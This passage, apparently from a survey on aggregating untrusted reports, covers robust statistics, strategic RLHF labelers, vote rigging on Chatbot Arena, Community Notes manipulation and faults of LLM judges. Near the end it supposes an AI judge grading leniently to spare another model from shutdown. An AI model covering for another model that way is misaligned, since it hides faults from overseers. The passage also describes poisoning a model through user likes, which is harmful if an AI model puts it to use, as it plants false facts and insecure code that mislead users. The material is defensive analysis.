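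The effect is smaller in a large group, because many honest scores lie near the middle. Suppose the honest scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and all the bad sources report scores above the middle. The median rises by 0.14 if bad sources make up 10% of the group, by 0.32 at 20%, and by 0.97 at 40%. The bad scores don't have to be extreme, because the median depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it. At 10% or 20%, bad scores only 0.5 above the honest median are enough to produce these shifts.

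Collecting more reports does not reduce this shift if the share of bad sources stays the same. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) explains why no other rule can avoid it either. If two possible true averages are close enough, an adversary can add bad reports to each case so that both produce the same data. The overseer then can't tell which average is true, even with unlimited reports. For normally distributed data, the unavoidable error is proportional to the share of bad reports.

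### Filtering reports made of many numbers

Outliers are harder to find when each report contains thousands of numbers. Such reports are common when many computers train a model together and each sends suggested changes to the model's parameters.

Suppose each honest report consists of 10,000 numbers, and each number equals the truth plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An honest report then lies about √10,000 = 100 units from the true point, so a bad report at the same distance looks no more extreme. But the errors in the honest reports point in different directions and largely cancel out. If 10% of the reports are bad and all err in the same direction, they move the mean by about 10 units.

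The simple robust rules don't solve this problem. Suppose each number in the bad reports is too high by 1. Taking the median of each number separately gives an error of 0.14 per number, which comes to 14 units over all 10,000 numbers. The geometric median is off by about 11. Both rules do worse than the mean, although both have a breakdown point of 50%.

The solution is to look for bad reports as a group. Diakonikolas and Kane describe a filtering algorithm that works as follows:

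1. Calculate the mean of the reports and their covariance matrix, which records how much the numbers vary and how they vary together.
2. Find the direction in which the reports vary most. This is the matrix's top eigenvector.
3. If the variance in that direction is not much larger than honest reports would produce, stop and return the mean.
4. Otherwise, measure how far each report lies along that direction, and remove or down-weight the most extreme ones.
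5. Repeat from step 1 with the remaining reports.

In the example, the honest reports have a variance of 1 in every direction. The variance of all the reports together is about 901 in the direction of the bad ones, so the algorithm finds the bad reports easily.

The method works because bad reports can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. If a share ε of the reports moves the mean by δ, those reports must lie on average δ/ε away from the truth in that direction. They therefore add at least

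ε · (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance. If 10% of the reports move the mean by 1 unit, they add at least 10 to a variance that should be 1. Low variance in every direction is therefore good evidence that the mean is close to the truth. The algorithm doesn't have to find every bad report, because those that remain do little harm. It usually removes some honest reports too, but a careful choice of what to remove in step 4 ensures that it removes more bad ones.

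Diakonikolas and Kane show that the remaining error depends on the share ε of bad reports but not on how many numbers each report contains. When the noise is roughly normal, the error is proportional to ε√log(1/ε). This holds even against an adversary who inspects all the honest reports and then replaces a share ε of them with anything. Few of the guarantees for other filters hold against an adversary that adaptive.

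The guarantee requires a number of reports at least proportional to d/ε², where d is how many numbers each report contains and ε is the fraction of reports that are bad. Leaving out constants, that is a million reports when each contains 10,000 numbers and 10% are bad. With five numbers per report it is only 500, but the simpler rules then work almost as well, because their extra error grows only with √d.

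The overseer must also know roughly how much honest reports vary. If a fifth of honest raters share an unusual view, the direction of greatest variance may be the one that separates them from the rest. The algorithm would then falsely exclude them as outliers.

### When bad sources are no longer a minority

If half of the sources report scores around 3 and the other half around 8, the overseer can't tell from the reports alone which half is honest. So without trusted data or other outside knowledge, no robust rule can have a breakdown point above one half for large groups.

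The overseer can still narrow the answer down, because only a few separate groups can be as large as the honest one. A list-decodable method returns a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) shows that this is often possible even when honest sources are a small minority. Bad reports that would greatly bias an answer also look different from the honest ones, so an algorithm can cluster them separately.

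The length of the list is proportional to 1/α, where α is the share of honest reports. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) describes an early guarantee that the distance between one answer on the list and the true mean is at most about 1/√α times the spread of the honest reports, ignoring constants and logarithms. If 10% of the reports are honest, the error could be about three times the spread, which may be too large for the answer to be useful. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) gives the first method that can make this error small. It applies to normally distributed data, and the length of its list doesn't depend on how many numbers each report contains.

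The overseer still has to choose from the list. *Learning from Untrusted Data* proposes choosing with a small amount of verified data, which serves the same purpose as the manager's ratings in Steinhardt and colleagues' method.

### Corruption before and after seeing the data

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of adversary. An oblivious adversary has to decide how to corrupt the data before seeing any of it. An adaptive adversary sees the whole sample before choosing which reports to change.

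*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which an adaptive adversary has much more influence than an oblivious one. Suppose a program counts the heads in 10,000 fair coin flips and accepts the sample if the number is divisible by 100. This happens about 1% of the time. An oblivious adversary who can corrupt 1% of the flips barely changes that probability. An adaptive adversary can count the heads first and then change at most 50 flips to reach a multiple of 100, so the program always accepts.

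Random subsampling removes this advantage. The overseer collects a million flips, lets the adversary change 1% of them, and then runs the program on 10,000 drawn at random. The adversary doesn't know which flips the program will use, so the probability of acceptance falls back to about 1%. Choosing gold questions after the raters have finished works for a similar reason.

Blanc and colleagues proved that an algorithm doesn't need this protection if it uses the data only through approximate averages, such as the share of reports above some value. Such an algorithm behaves almost the same against both adversaries. To their knowledge, every algorithm with proven robustness to adversarial noise could be written in this form. They also proved that subsampling protects any algorithm from an adversary who can only add reports, and conjectured that it works for other kinds of corruption.

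Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, proved the general result. If an algorithm needs n reports, the overseer should collect m reports and run it on a random n of them, with m proportional to

n⁴ · (ln d)² / ε⁴,

where d is the number of values to which the adversary could change a report and ε is the largest acceptable difference in the probability of any outcome. The adaptive adversary can then achieve almost nothing that an oblivious one couldn't. It follows that hiding the data from an adversary adds little robustness if the overseer can collect enough of it.

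For an algorithm that needs 100 scores from 0 to 10, with ε = 0.1, the formula gives a requirement of about 6 trillion scores if the constant is 1. The true requirement may be much lower, but Blanc and Valiant prove that some tasks need far more data against an adaptive adversary. One is estimating how many different values a source can produce when all are equally likely. Ignoring logarithmic factors, if there are about a million values, roughly a thousand samples are enough against an oblivious adversary who can delete some of them. Against an adaptive one, the overseer needs roughly a million. The overseer can estimate the number of values from a small sample by counting the few that appear twice, but an adaptive adversary sees the sample and can delete those repeats. Later work found a task with infinitely many possible values for which no finite sample is enough against an adaptive adversary,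 though a finite sample is enough against an oblivious one.

These theorems apply to a single batch of data in which the adversary controls a fixed share. They don't cover sources that observe the overseer's decisions and change their reports in the next round.

### Panels of LLM judges

Some developers have several LLM judges score each answer and then average the scores. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) replaces the average with the geometric median. The paper tests this method, called RoPoLL, on scores from 13 openly available judges with between 4 billion and 675 billion parameters. The judges scored answers from three benchmarks, HelpSteer 2, HelpSteer 3 and UltraFeedback, which supply reference scores from people or GPT-4.

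Most of the tests used panels of three judges. The researchers replaced each judge's scores for an answer with bad ones at a fixed rate between 0% and 50%. They used four kinds of bad scores: all zeros, the reverse of the correct scores, random choices between the lowest and highest score for each quality, and extremely large numbers.

The geometric median clearly helped against the random extremes. On HelpSteer 2, with 30% of the judges' reports corrupted, a panel with 38 billion parameters in total had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the average. The largest single judge had an error of 1.55 at the same corruption rate. With zeros or reversed scores, the two rules' errors differed by at most 0.3 for the panel the researchers examined in most detail.

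When 40% of the scores were extremely large, the average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median about 9.2. This is the most dramatic result, but it is less useful than it looks because HelpSteer 2 scores run from 0 to 4, and a program could reject anything outside that range. Even the geometric median's error is larger than any guess within the scale could produce.

The geometric median performs poorly at high corruption rates because a panel of three can tolerate only one bad judge. If each judge's report is independently corrupted 30% of the time, two or more are bad in about 22% of cases. At a corruption rate of 50%, two or more are bad in half of cases.

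Averaging is better when the errors have no consistent direction. When the researchers replaced judges' reports with the correct scores plus normally distributed noise, averaging and the geometric median both improved as more of these reports were added, and averaging was slightly ahead. With no added corruption, the geometric median increased the error by up to 6.4%, and typically by about 1%. That increase is worth accepting if biased failures are common. In practice, the share of replies that the scoring program couldn't read averaged 0.6% on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3, but reached 33% for the smallest judge on HelpSteer 3.

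All the corruption in these tests was preset, and no judge knew the rule or changed its scores in response to it. The results support RoPoLL as protection against broken judges, but they don't show how it would perform against a corrupt judge that keeps its scores within the honest range. The geometric median also can't correct mistakes that most of the judges share.

### Labelers who want to steer the model

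Robust rules limit how far a source can move the result, but the source may still gain by lying. A rule is strategyproof if no source can get a result it prefers by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues study whether RLHF can be strategyproof when labelers have different preferences and each wants the model to follow their own.

In the model, each answer has a list of features, and each labeler gives each feature a weight. A labeler's satisfaction with an answer is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that labeler's weight for it. The developer estimates each labeler's weights from their comparisons and wants to maximise welfare, meaning the labelers' average satisfaction.

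Suppose Ann cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on each, and answer B scores 0.75 on detail and 0 on warmth.

| Ann's reported weights (detail, warmth) | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Chosen answer | Ann's true satisfaction | Ben's true satisfaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0), honest | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 | 0 |

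By pretending to dislike warmth, Ann cancels out Ben's preference and gets the answer she wants.

The worst case, in which one labeler ruins the result for everyone else, works in a similar way. Suppose ten labelers each give helpfulness a weight of 1, and an eleventh cares only about a second feature. Answer A is very helpful. Answer B is unhelpful but has a little of the second feature and a lot of a third feature that nobody cares about. If the eleventh labeler claims to give the third feature a weight of 10, B narrowly wins. Total satisfaction falls from about 10 to almost zero, and the liar gains only a tiny amount. The example works only if one labeler can report a preference as strong as those of the other ten combined.

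Limiting the strength of reported preferences would stop this attack, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare with k labelers, or 1% with 100 labelers.

The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the theory of voting. According to this theorem, if a strategyproof voting rule always picks one winner and at least three candidates can win, the rule must be a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins. The proof has four steps:

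1. Turn any election into an RLHF problem. Each candidate becomes an answer, and each voter becomes a labeler who values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and everything else at almost 0.
2. Let the training method choose an answer, and declare that candidate the winner. If the training method is strategyproof, so is this voting rule.
3. By the theorem, the rule must either be a dictatorship or never choose more than two of the candidates.
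4. Find an election in which the rule does badly. Under a dictatorship, suppose the dictator's favourite is everyone else's last choice, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite gives a total satisfaction of about 1, but the other answer would give almost k. If only two candidates can ever win, suppose that all the voters value both at almost 0.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't help. If every labeler has a different favourite but the same second choice, a random dictator always picks an answer that satisfies only one of them, even though the second choice would satisfy everyone.

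The paper's own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, does better by making further assumptions. It estimates each labeler's weights and their uncertainty ranges separately, then takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the model that does best in the worst case within the remaining uncertainty.

Suppose for now that the method has the exact reported weights. If the median weight for a feature is positive, the model should have as much of that feature as possible, and if it is negative, as little as possible. This amounts to a majority vote on each feature. Someone who wants more warmth gains nothing by exaggerating, because a larger positive weight doesn't move the median across zero, and reporting a negative weight could only make the model less warm.

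This argument assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, which is often unrealistic. For example, an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The proof also assumes that satisfaction is a weighted sum of known features, and that each labeler's comparisons contain enough information about every model that a lie could produce.

With real comparisons, the weights are only estimates, so a labeler can sometimes gain a little by lying. This gain is at most proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons per labeler. The loss of welfare is at most proportional to

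√(d/k) + k · √(d/n),

leaving out logarithms and the effects of uneven data. Because of the factor k in the second term, doubling the number of labelers requires four times as many comparisons from each of them to keep that term the same.

The bound on welfare also relies on the median weight being close to the average in large groups, which is not true when preferences are skewed. Suppose 60 labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40 give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so welfare is highest when the model has as much of the feature as possible. But the median is −0.1, so the method would remove the feature.

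The guarantee also covers only labelers who act alone. Two minorities could trade votes, each supporting the feature that matters most to the other, and both could win something they would have lost by reporting honestly.

### Small biases that add up

A bias that does little harm in one round can do a lot of harm over thousands. In distributed learning, many computers, called workers, train one model together. In each round, every worker uses its own data to calculate a gradient, which shows how to change the model's parameters to reduce its error. A central server combines the gradients, updates the model and starts the next round.

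Honest gradients differ because each is computed from a small random sample of data, so bad workers can hide a small bias among these differences. If the combined update is off by 0.14 in the same direction every round, the errors add up to 1,400 after 10,000 rounds. Random noise of the same size would add up to only about 14, because most of it cancels out. In real training, the honest gradients pull the model back as it drifts, but the pull is weak where the model's error changes little with its parameters.

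Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can prevent this if it ignores which worker sent which gradient in earlier rounds. For some problems, the model is left with an error of at least the order of

δσ²/μ,

however long training lasts. Here δ is the share of bad workers, σ² is the variance of honest gradients, and μ measures how strongly the honest gradients pull the model back. Medians, trimmed means and geometric medians all have this weakness when the server applies them to each round separately.

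One solution is for each worker to send a running average of its recent gradients, called its momentum, instead of its latest gradient. The server then applies a robust rule to these averages. Suppose an honest worker's gradient has a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and a bad worker adds a bias of 0.5. The noise hides this bias in a single round, but averaging over 100 rounds reduces the noise to about 0.1, so the bias stands out clearly. The bad worker has to make the bias much smaller to stay hidden.

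The paper also proposes a robust rule called centered clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result, pulls any report that lies more than a set distance away back to that distance, and averages the reports. With 100 workers, no single worker can move the result by more than a hundredth of that distance from its previous value. In a test on images of handwritten digits with no bad workers, half of the images showed one digit and a quarter showed another. Median-based rules learned only those two digits and reached 75% accuracy, because they treated gradients from the rarer digits as outliers. Centered clipping didn't have this problem. In tests with bad workers, momentum generally improved all the rules.

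The same idea could expose a rater who slightly favours one company's answers. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, a bias of 0.3 can't be seen in one rating but is clear in an average of 400, where the margin of error is about 0.1. However, Karimireddy and colleagues assume that all honest workers would agree if the noise were removed. Honest raters often have lasting disagreements, and a long record would reveal these as clearly as it reveals bias.

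Methods that use memory also depend on stable identities. If different workers can be bad in each round, the limit on methods without memory applies to every method. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) demonstrates this using three workers over 3,000 rounds. When the bad behaviour moved from one worker to another, it contaminated all their running averages, and training drifted toward worse solutions. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering all participants in advance, perhaps with some form of identification, so that a bad worker can't pose as someone else or as several people.

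## Votes and feedback from anonymous users

On public websites, anyone can vote on which of two AI answers is better or click a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply, and a new account may take only a minute to create. The site therefore doesn't know how many people are behind its accounts, and excluding an account doesn't exclude its owner, who may be running many others. By contrast, a company that hires 100 raters knows how many people it is dealing with and can keep a dismissed rater from coming back.

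Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, described this problem in peer-to-peer networks, where strangers' computers share work. These networks often guard against faulty machines through redundancy, which fails if one person owns all the supposedly separate machines. Douceur showed that without a central authority, one participant can pose as many, except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions.

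The same weakness affects any rule that tolerates a limited share of bad reports, such as the median. More than 500 of 1,000 paid raters would have to collude to form a dishonest majority, but if accounts are free, one person could use a simple program to create enough of them to outnumber the honest users.

A trusted agency could certify that each person has only one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* calls this the only approach that could completely stop people from using multiple identities, but in practice someone has to check people manually or in person and cancel lost and stolen identities. Such checks are a heavy burden for people who only want to compare two chatbots.

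Most sites settle for making extra identities expensive. If a new account costs $3 and a filter excludes it after ten dishonest votes, each of those votes costs 30 cents. If the filter excludes it only after 100, each costs 3 cents. When accounts are free, even a very accurate filter does little more than inconvenience the attacker.

### Why newcomers have to earn trust

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities whose members can drop a bad reputation by changing their names. If established members treat newcomers as well as they treat each other, a cheat loses nothing by starting again. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built a good reputation.

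Suppose someone can gain $5 by cheating once, and a user with a good reputation earns $1 more per interaction than a newcomer. Newcomers then have to wait at least five interactions for full trust, because a shorter wait would make it profitable to cheat and start again under a new identity. Honest newcomers have to wait just as long, since nobody can tell them from returning cheats.

Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than one in which newcomers are distrusted. The result applies to large groups whose members meet at random, eventually leave, can change their identities and sometimes make mistakes. Distrust of newcomers is therefore an unavoidable drawback of letting anyone join such a group.

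The influence limiter gives a new account almost no influence, so on a public voting site, a visitor who votes three times and never returns would hardly count.

### Voting on chatbots

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two randomly chosen models and picks the better one. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. It turns the votes into scores with the formula that reward models use, in which A beats B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)).

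The first defence is to hide the models' names, because a voter who wants to promote a model has to know which answer came from it. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found this defence weak, because they could recognise a chosen model's answers more than 95% of the time. When they added biased votes to an offline copy of the leaderboard's records, roughly a thousand were enough to change the ranking.

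The number of votes needed to raise a model's rank varied widely. The model in fifth place needed 322 votes to reach fourth and 3,127 to reach first, while the model in fourth place needed 1,236 to gain one place. Low-ranked models usually have fewer votes and are easier to move. The lowest-ranked model rose four places with 381 votes. Arena said at the time that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking.

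The attacker also has to go through many comparisons that don't include the favoured model. In the simulation, casting those 322 votes took about 18,000 prompts, which would be easy to notice if they all came from one account.

*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the site has more than 190 models, so only about 1% of comparisons involve any given one. Votes on the other 99% can also affect that model's ranking, because the site calculates all the scores together.

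For example, suppose model T has been compared only with model X, and each won half the time, so their scores are equal. X has also won 50 of its 100 comparisons with model Y. If X then wins 50 more votes against Y, its record becomes 100 wins and 50 losses, and its score rises to ln(100/50) = 0.69 above Y's. T's score rises with X's, although T received no new votes, and T's predicted chance of beating Y goes from 50% to 67%.

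In Min and colleagues' simulations, 20,000 biased votes raised a model by about four places on average when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included it, and by about ten when the attacker voted on all comparisons. In a separate test, a model rose five or six places even though it never appeared in the new comparisons. A site therefore can't protect a model's rank by watching only the votes on that model.

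### What login and rate limits add

Huang and colleagues express the cost of an attack as

D + ⌈N/m⌉ · a + N · v,

where D is the one-time cost of learning to recognise the model, N is the number of prompts, m is how many prompts each account may submit, a is the price of an account and v is the cost of each prompt. The symbol ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. They estimate D at $440, which is nearly the whole cost if the site has no defences.

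The table applies the formula to the 18,000 prompts in the example above, assuming an account costs $3 and solving a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop automated programs) costs 1 cent.

| Defence | Added cost to the attacker |
| --- | --- |
| Login, with no limit per account | $3 |
| Login and a limit of 100 prompts per account | $540 |
| Login and a limit of 20 prompts per account | $2,700 |
| CAPTCHA for every prompt | $180 |
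| Counting only votes on new prompts, at $2.20 per prompt | $39,600 |

Login and rate limits work best together, because an attacker needs only one account if there is no limit, and a visitor who doesn't have to log in can more easily evade the limit by posing as someone else. Both measures also affect honest users. People may behave differently once they have to identify themselves. Huang and colleagues suggest that a site could set the limit at the median user's activity, but that would restrict up to half of its honest users.

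The $2.20 in the last row, which makes that defence look by far the strongest, is probably an overestimate of the attacker's cost. Huang and colleagues' estimate assumes that the attacker has to learn to recognise the model's answers to each new prompt separately, but Min and colleagues' recognition method also worked on new prompts.

### Testing a user's votes

A site can also look for users whose votes don't resemble those of honest people. Huang and colleagues propose a test with four steps:

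1. Use past votes to estimate how likely an honest user is to cast each possible vote.
2. Multiply these probabilities for the votes that a user actually cast.
3. Simulate many honest users who cast the same number of votes, and do the same calculation for each.
4. Flag the real user if at least 99% of the simulated users have more probable votes.

At this threshold, the test also flags about 1% of honest users, or 1,000 out of 100,000. Those with unusual tastes are the most likely to be flagged.

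The test works well against attackers who vote at random on comparisons they don't care about. But if they follow the site's public ranking on those comparisons, their votes look normal and they easily avoid detection. The site could publish a slightly inaccurate ranking, so that attackers who copy it also copy its errors. Larger errors make these attackers easier to catch but make the ranking less useful to everyone else. And if each account sees a different version, someone with many accounts could compare the versions.

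The simplest of the three defences Min and colleagues tested suspends users who cast the same vote many times in a row. It removed 80% of the gain from a crude attack, but attackers can avoid it by varying their votes. Another was Huang and colleagues' test. It caught one of Min and colleagues' two indirect methods until the attacker mixed in some ordinary votes, which cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. The other indirect method was hard to detect even without ordinary votes mixed in.

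The third defence filters votes instead of users, so having many accounts doesn't help the attacker. It discards a vote for the weaker model when past results give the stronger one more than a 70% chance of winning. Models in the simulation still rose six or seven places. The filter also removes valid votes. If one model really wins 75% of its comparisons with another, the filter discards the 25% it loses, and the new votes show it winning every time. Errors in the ranking will also take longer to correct, because the filter rejects votes that contradict past results.

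Arena has adopted some of these defences. Before Huang and colleagues' study, it already had bot protection, rate limits and a way to detect malicious users, and it was adding login and CAPTCHAs when they published. In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In January 2026, it began applying its vote filters more consistently, and the rankings barely changed. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a prompt can vote on the resulting videos. Arena also collects at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, according to its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

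The changelog describes the September filter as removing arbitrary votes, which are the easiest kind to detect. It doesn't explain the test, which gives attackers less information but also keeps outsiders from judging how well the filter works. It's also unclear how much the site relies on login. Arena's *FAQ* invites people to submit as many votes as they like, and *Arena (AI platform)*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists registration as optional. If registration is optional, a limit per account is weak protection.

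### Likes and dislikes as training data

Biased feedback can change a model itself if the developer trains on it, not just the model's ranking, as biased votes on Arena do. Developers use likes and dislikes from ordinary users as well as paid ratings, and one might reasonably expect millions of honest users to outweigh one malicious person.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) shows that an ordinary user can corrupt a model even if they can only write prompts and like or dislike its answers. Once the developer trains on this feedback, the model may repeat invented facts or false financial news, or write insecure code, even when other people ask about the subject in a completely different way.

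Most of the experiments used a language model with 7 billion parameters. In one, 10% of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. To measure the largest effect such training could have, the researchers first inserted malicious examples directly, which an ordinary user can't do. The model then chose the invented fact in 97% of multiple-choice questions and gave it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only slightly, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

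A large developer's data would contain a much smaller share of malicious examples. In a set of ten million ratings, 200 bad ones make up 0.002%. Hillel and colleagues cite recent evidence that the number of bad examples matters more than their share, but it is uncertain how far that applies to feedback on the largest models.

Many of the usual filters would miss this kind of feedback. Gold questions don't work here because users choose their own prompts. Reliability estimates and robust averages need several people to rate the same answer, but usually only one person has seen it. Testing the model's general ability after training wouldn't help much, because the score barely changes.

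Limiting how many ratings the developer uses from each account would help a little. With a limit of ten, 200 malicious ratings would require 20 accounts, or $60 at $3 each. Removing near-identical prompts would catch a careless attacker. Checking the content of the answers that users liked is more promising. Software can find many kinds of insecure code, and a fact-checker can reject claims that contradict reliable sources. But an invented story about an obscure subject or yesterday's news may not contradict any of those sources.

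The developer could also ask randomly selected people to rate answers to prompts that others wrote. A malicious user, unable to choose what to rate, would then rarely see the answer they wanted to promote. But this feedback is valuable because people are judging answers to their own questions, and the developer would lose that.

### Community Notes

The social network X uses a published filter to decide which fact-checks to display. In its Community Notes system, users write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X displays a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have introduced similar systems.

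Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the model behind the filter. It predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as

μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n.

| Term | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| μ | average rating across all users and notes |
| i_u | how generous the rater is |
| i_n | how helpful the note is, after allowing for the other terms |
| f_u, f_n | viewpoints of the rater and the note, usually close to political orientation |

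The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty for large values. A note generally needs an i_n above 0.40 to appear under a post. If only people on one political side like a note, the product f_u · f_n accounts for most of their support, and i_n stays low.

The next table shows this for a note with 100 ratings. It assumes two groups of raters, with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, who all have average generosity. It also assumes a μ of 0.17 and penalty weights of 0.15 on i_n and 0.03 on f_n.

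| Ratings | Share who found it helpful | i_n |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 from one side, all helpful | 100% | 0.35 |
| 90 helpful from one side, 10 not helpful from the other | 90% | 0.32 |
| 90 from one side and 10 from the other, all helpful | 100% | 0.61 |
| 50 from each side, all helpful | 100% | 0.72 |

A simple majority vote would display all four notes, but this filter displays only the last two. A large crowd from one side can't get a note displayed without support from the other. But ten supporters from the other side raise the score from 0.35 to 0.61, so a few accounts that only appear to hold opposing views could have a lot of influence.

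The system also removes raters who seem unreliable because their ratings match its own verdicts less than two-thirds of the time (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). This resembles weighting raters by past accuracy, except that the verdicts come from the ratings themselves and not from an independent outcome.

### Useful notes that nobody sees

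The requirement for agreement keeps most notes from being published. By January 2025, users had written 1.85 million notes. About 8% had the status "helpful", 4% were "not helpful", and 88% still needed more ratings. Published notes took 26 hours on average to appear, and by then most people who would see the post had probably seen it. Many unpublished notes are not worth publishing, but Truong and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of misleading posts with an accurate note never displayed it.

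Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters, so they knew which notes were helpful. Even when all raters were honest, the system usually left more than 40% of the helpful notes unpublished. The unpublished share exceeded 80% when raters differed greatly in how generous they were. It was 1.3% in a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note. That suggests the main problem is too few ratings per note, although the notes and raters in the two simulations also differed in other ways.

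The researchers then added bad raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. The reliability filter removed most of them while they made up less than about 10% of raters. At about 12%, the bad raters changed so many verdicts that their ratings began to match the verdicts, and the filter stopped removing them. The system then published none of the helpful notes.

A group that targets only one side's notes can suppress them without affecting the rest. The group needed about 20% of raters in the basic simulation, and as few as 5% when honest raters were also polarised or rated mostly their own side's notes. The share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, so X could watch for a sudden drop. These figures depend on how the simulated raters behave, and nobody knows what share of real raters act in bad faith.

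### Faking agreement between opponents

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, that a few accounts could get a poor note published. The model estimates an account's viewpoint entirely from its past ratings, so one person can create accounts that seem to disagree and then use them to support the same note.

In an offline test on X's real data, up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings could reach the threshold with fewer than ten extra ratings. None of the notes with scores below −0.05 could. In rare cases, a rating of "not helpful" would raise a note's score.

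Ten ratings would cost about $30.50, nearly all of it for phone plans to verify ten accounts. To break the whole system, an attacker would need to control 12% of raters. That would mean adding about 157,000 accounts to the 1.15 million in Truong and colleagues' data, at a cost of roughly $470,000 a month.

The $30.50 covers only the core model, and X has other safeguards. It looks for accounts that often rate the same notes, so an attacker who reuses accounts becomes easier to spot. It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters. It also requires at least four helpful ratings from each side, but this adds little protection when the fake accounts cover both sides.

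As part of the study, X added a safeguard that calculates a second score using only ratings X has requested from contributors. The system holds the note back if the two scores differ too much. Attackers can choose which notes to rate, but not which ones X asks them about. If X asked 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need 100 times as many accounts, at a cost of about $3,000 per note.

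This figure comes from a cost model, not real attacks, and four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes. The safeguard could also hold back good notes, because two scores can differ by chance when X has received only a few of the ratings it requested. But raising the threshold or requiring more ratings would slow down every note, and the system already publishes most notes late or not at all.

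X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings. Attackers can use both to predict how the system will score a note, and Selvam and colleagues estimate that the data processing costs at most $20. But publishing the code and ratings also allowed both research groups to find these weaknesses. X introduced the new safeguard before Selvam and colleagues published their paper.

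## AI judges and monitors as sources

Language models now do much of the judging and monitoring that people used to do. Their verdicts can be wrong for reasons that the usual checks on human raters miss, even though models don't get bored or rush to the next paid task.

### Three causes of wrong verdicts

Some judges have a fixed bias toward a feature unrelated to quality, such as an answer's length or position. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on 419 deliberately difficult pairs of answers. When they swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest judge changed its verdict on 32% of the pairs. Four judges that were more accurate still changed theirs on 12% to 15%. Meaningless padding also swayed the better judges, though less than the smallest one.

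The text a judge reads can also manipulate its scores. For example, if a judge has a fixed bias toward answers with references, an answer can score higher by citing an impressive source that doesn't exist. Manipulation is more dangerous than the bias alone because a model trained on that judge's scores will add more and more references.

Finally, a judge's verdict may depend on its consequences. The judge might grade an answer correctly in a practice run but grade the same answer more generously when a low score would lead someone to shut down the model that wrote it.

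An overseer can test for each cause by changing one thing and holding the rest constant.

| Cause | Check | Sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed bias | Swap the order of the answers, or change their length and formatting but not their content | The verdict changes |
| Manipulation by the text | Have the judge score a version that contains only the answer's claims, and have people check the highest-scoring answers | The score drops, or people rate the answers much lower than the judge did |
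| Dependence on consequences | Show the judge the same answer with different statements about who wrote it and what the verdict will decide | The verdict changes |

Ordinary gold questions can miss all of these faults. They reveal a preference for long answers only if the right answer is sometimes the short one, and susceptibility to manipulation only if some of the questions contain it. They reveal that a judge's verdicts depend on their consequences only if the judge believes its verdict on the gold question matters. Comparing several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

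### How many votes a panel is worth

Suppose n judges score the same items. Each judge's errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If the judges were independent, the variance would be σ²/n. The panel is therefore as precise as a smaller number of independent judges:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

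The effective number of judges equals the size of the panel when ρ is 0 and falls to one when ρ is 1. For values in between, it cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many judges the overseer adds.

| Judges | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.20 | ρ = 0.39 | ρ = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.03 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.04 |
| 9 | 9 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 1.05 |
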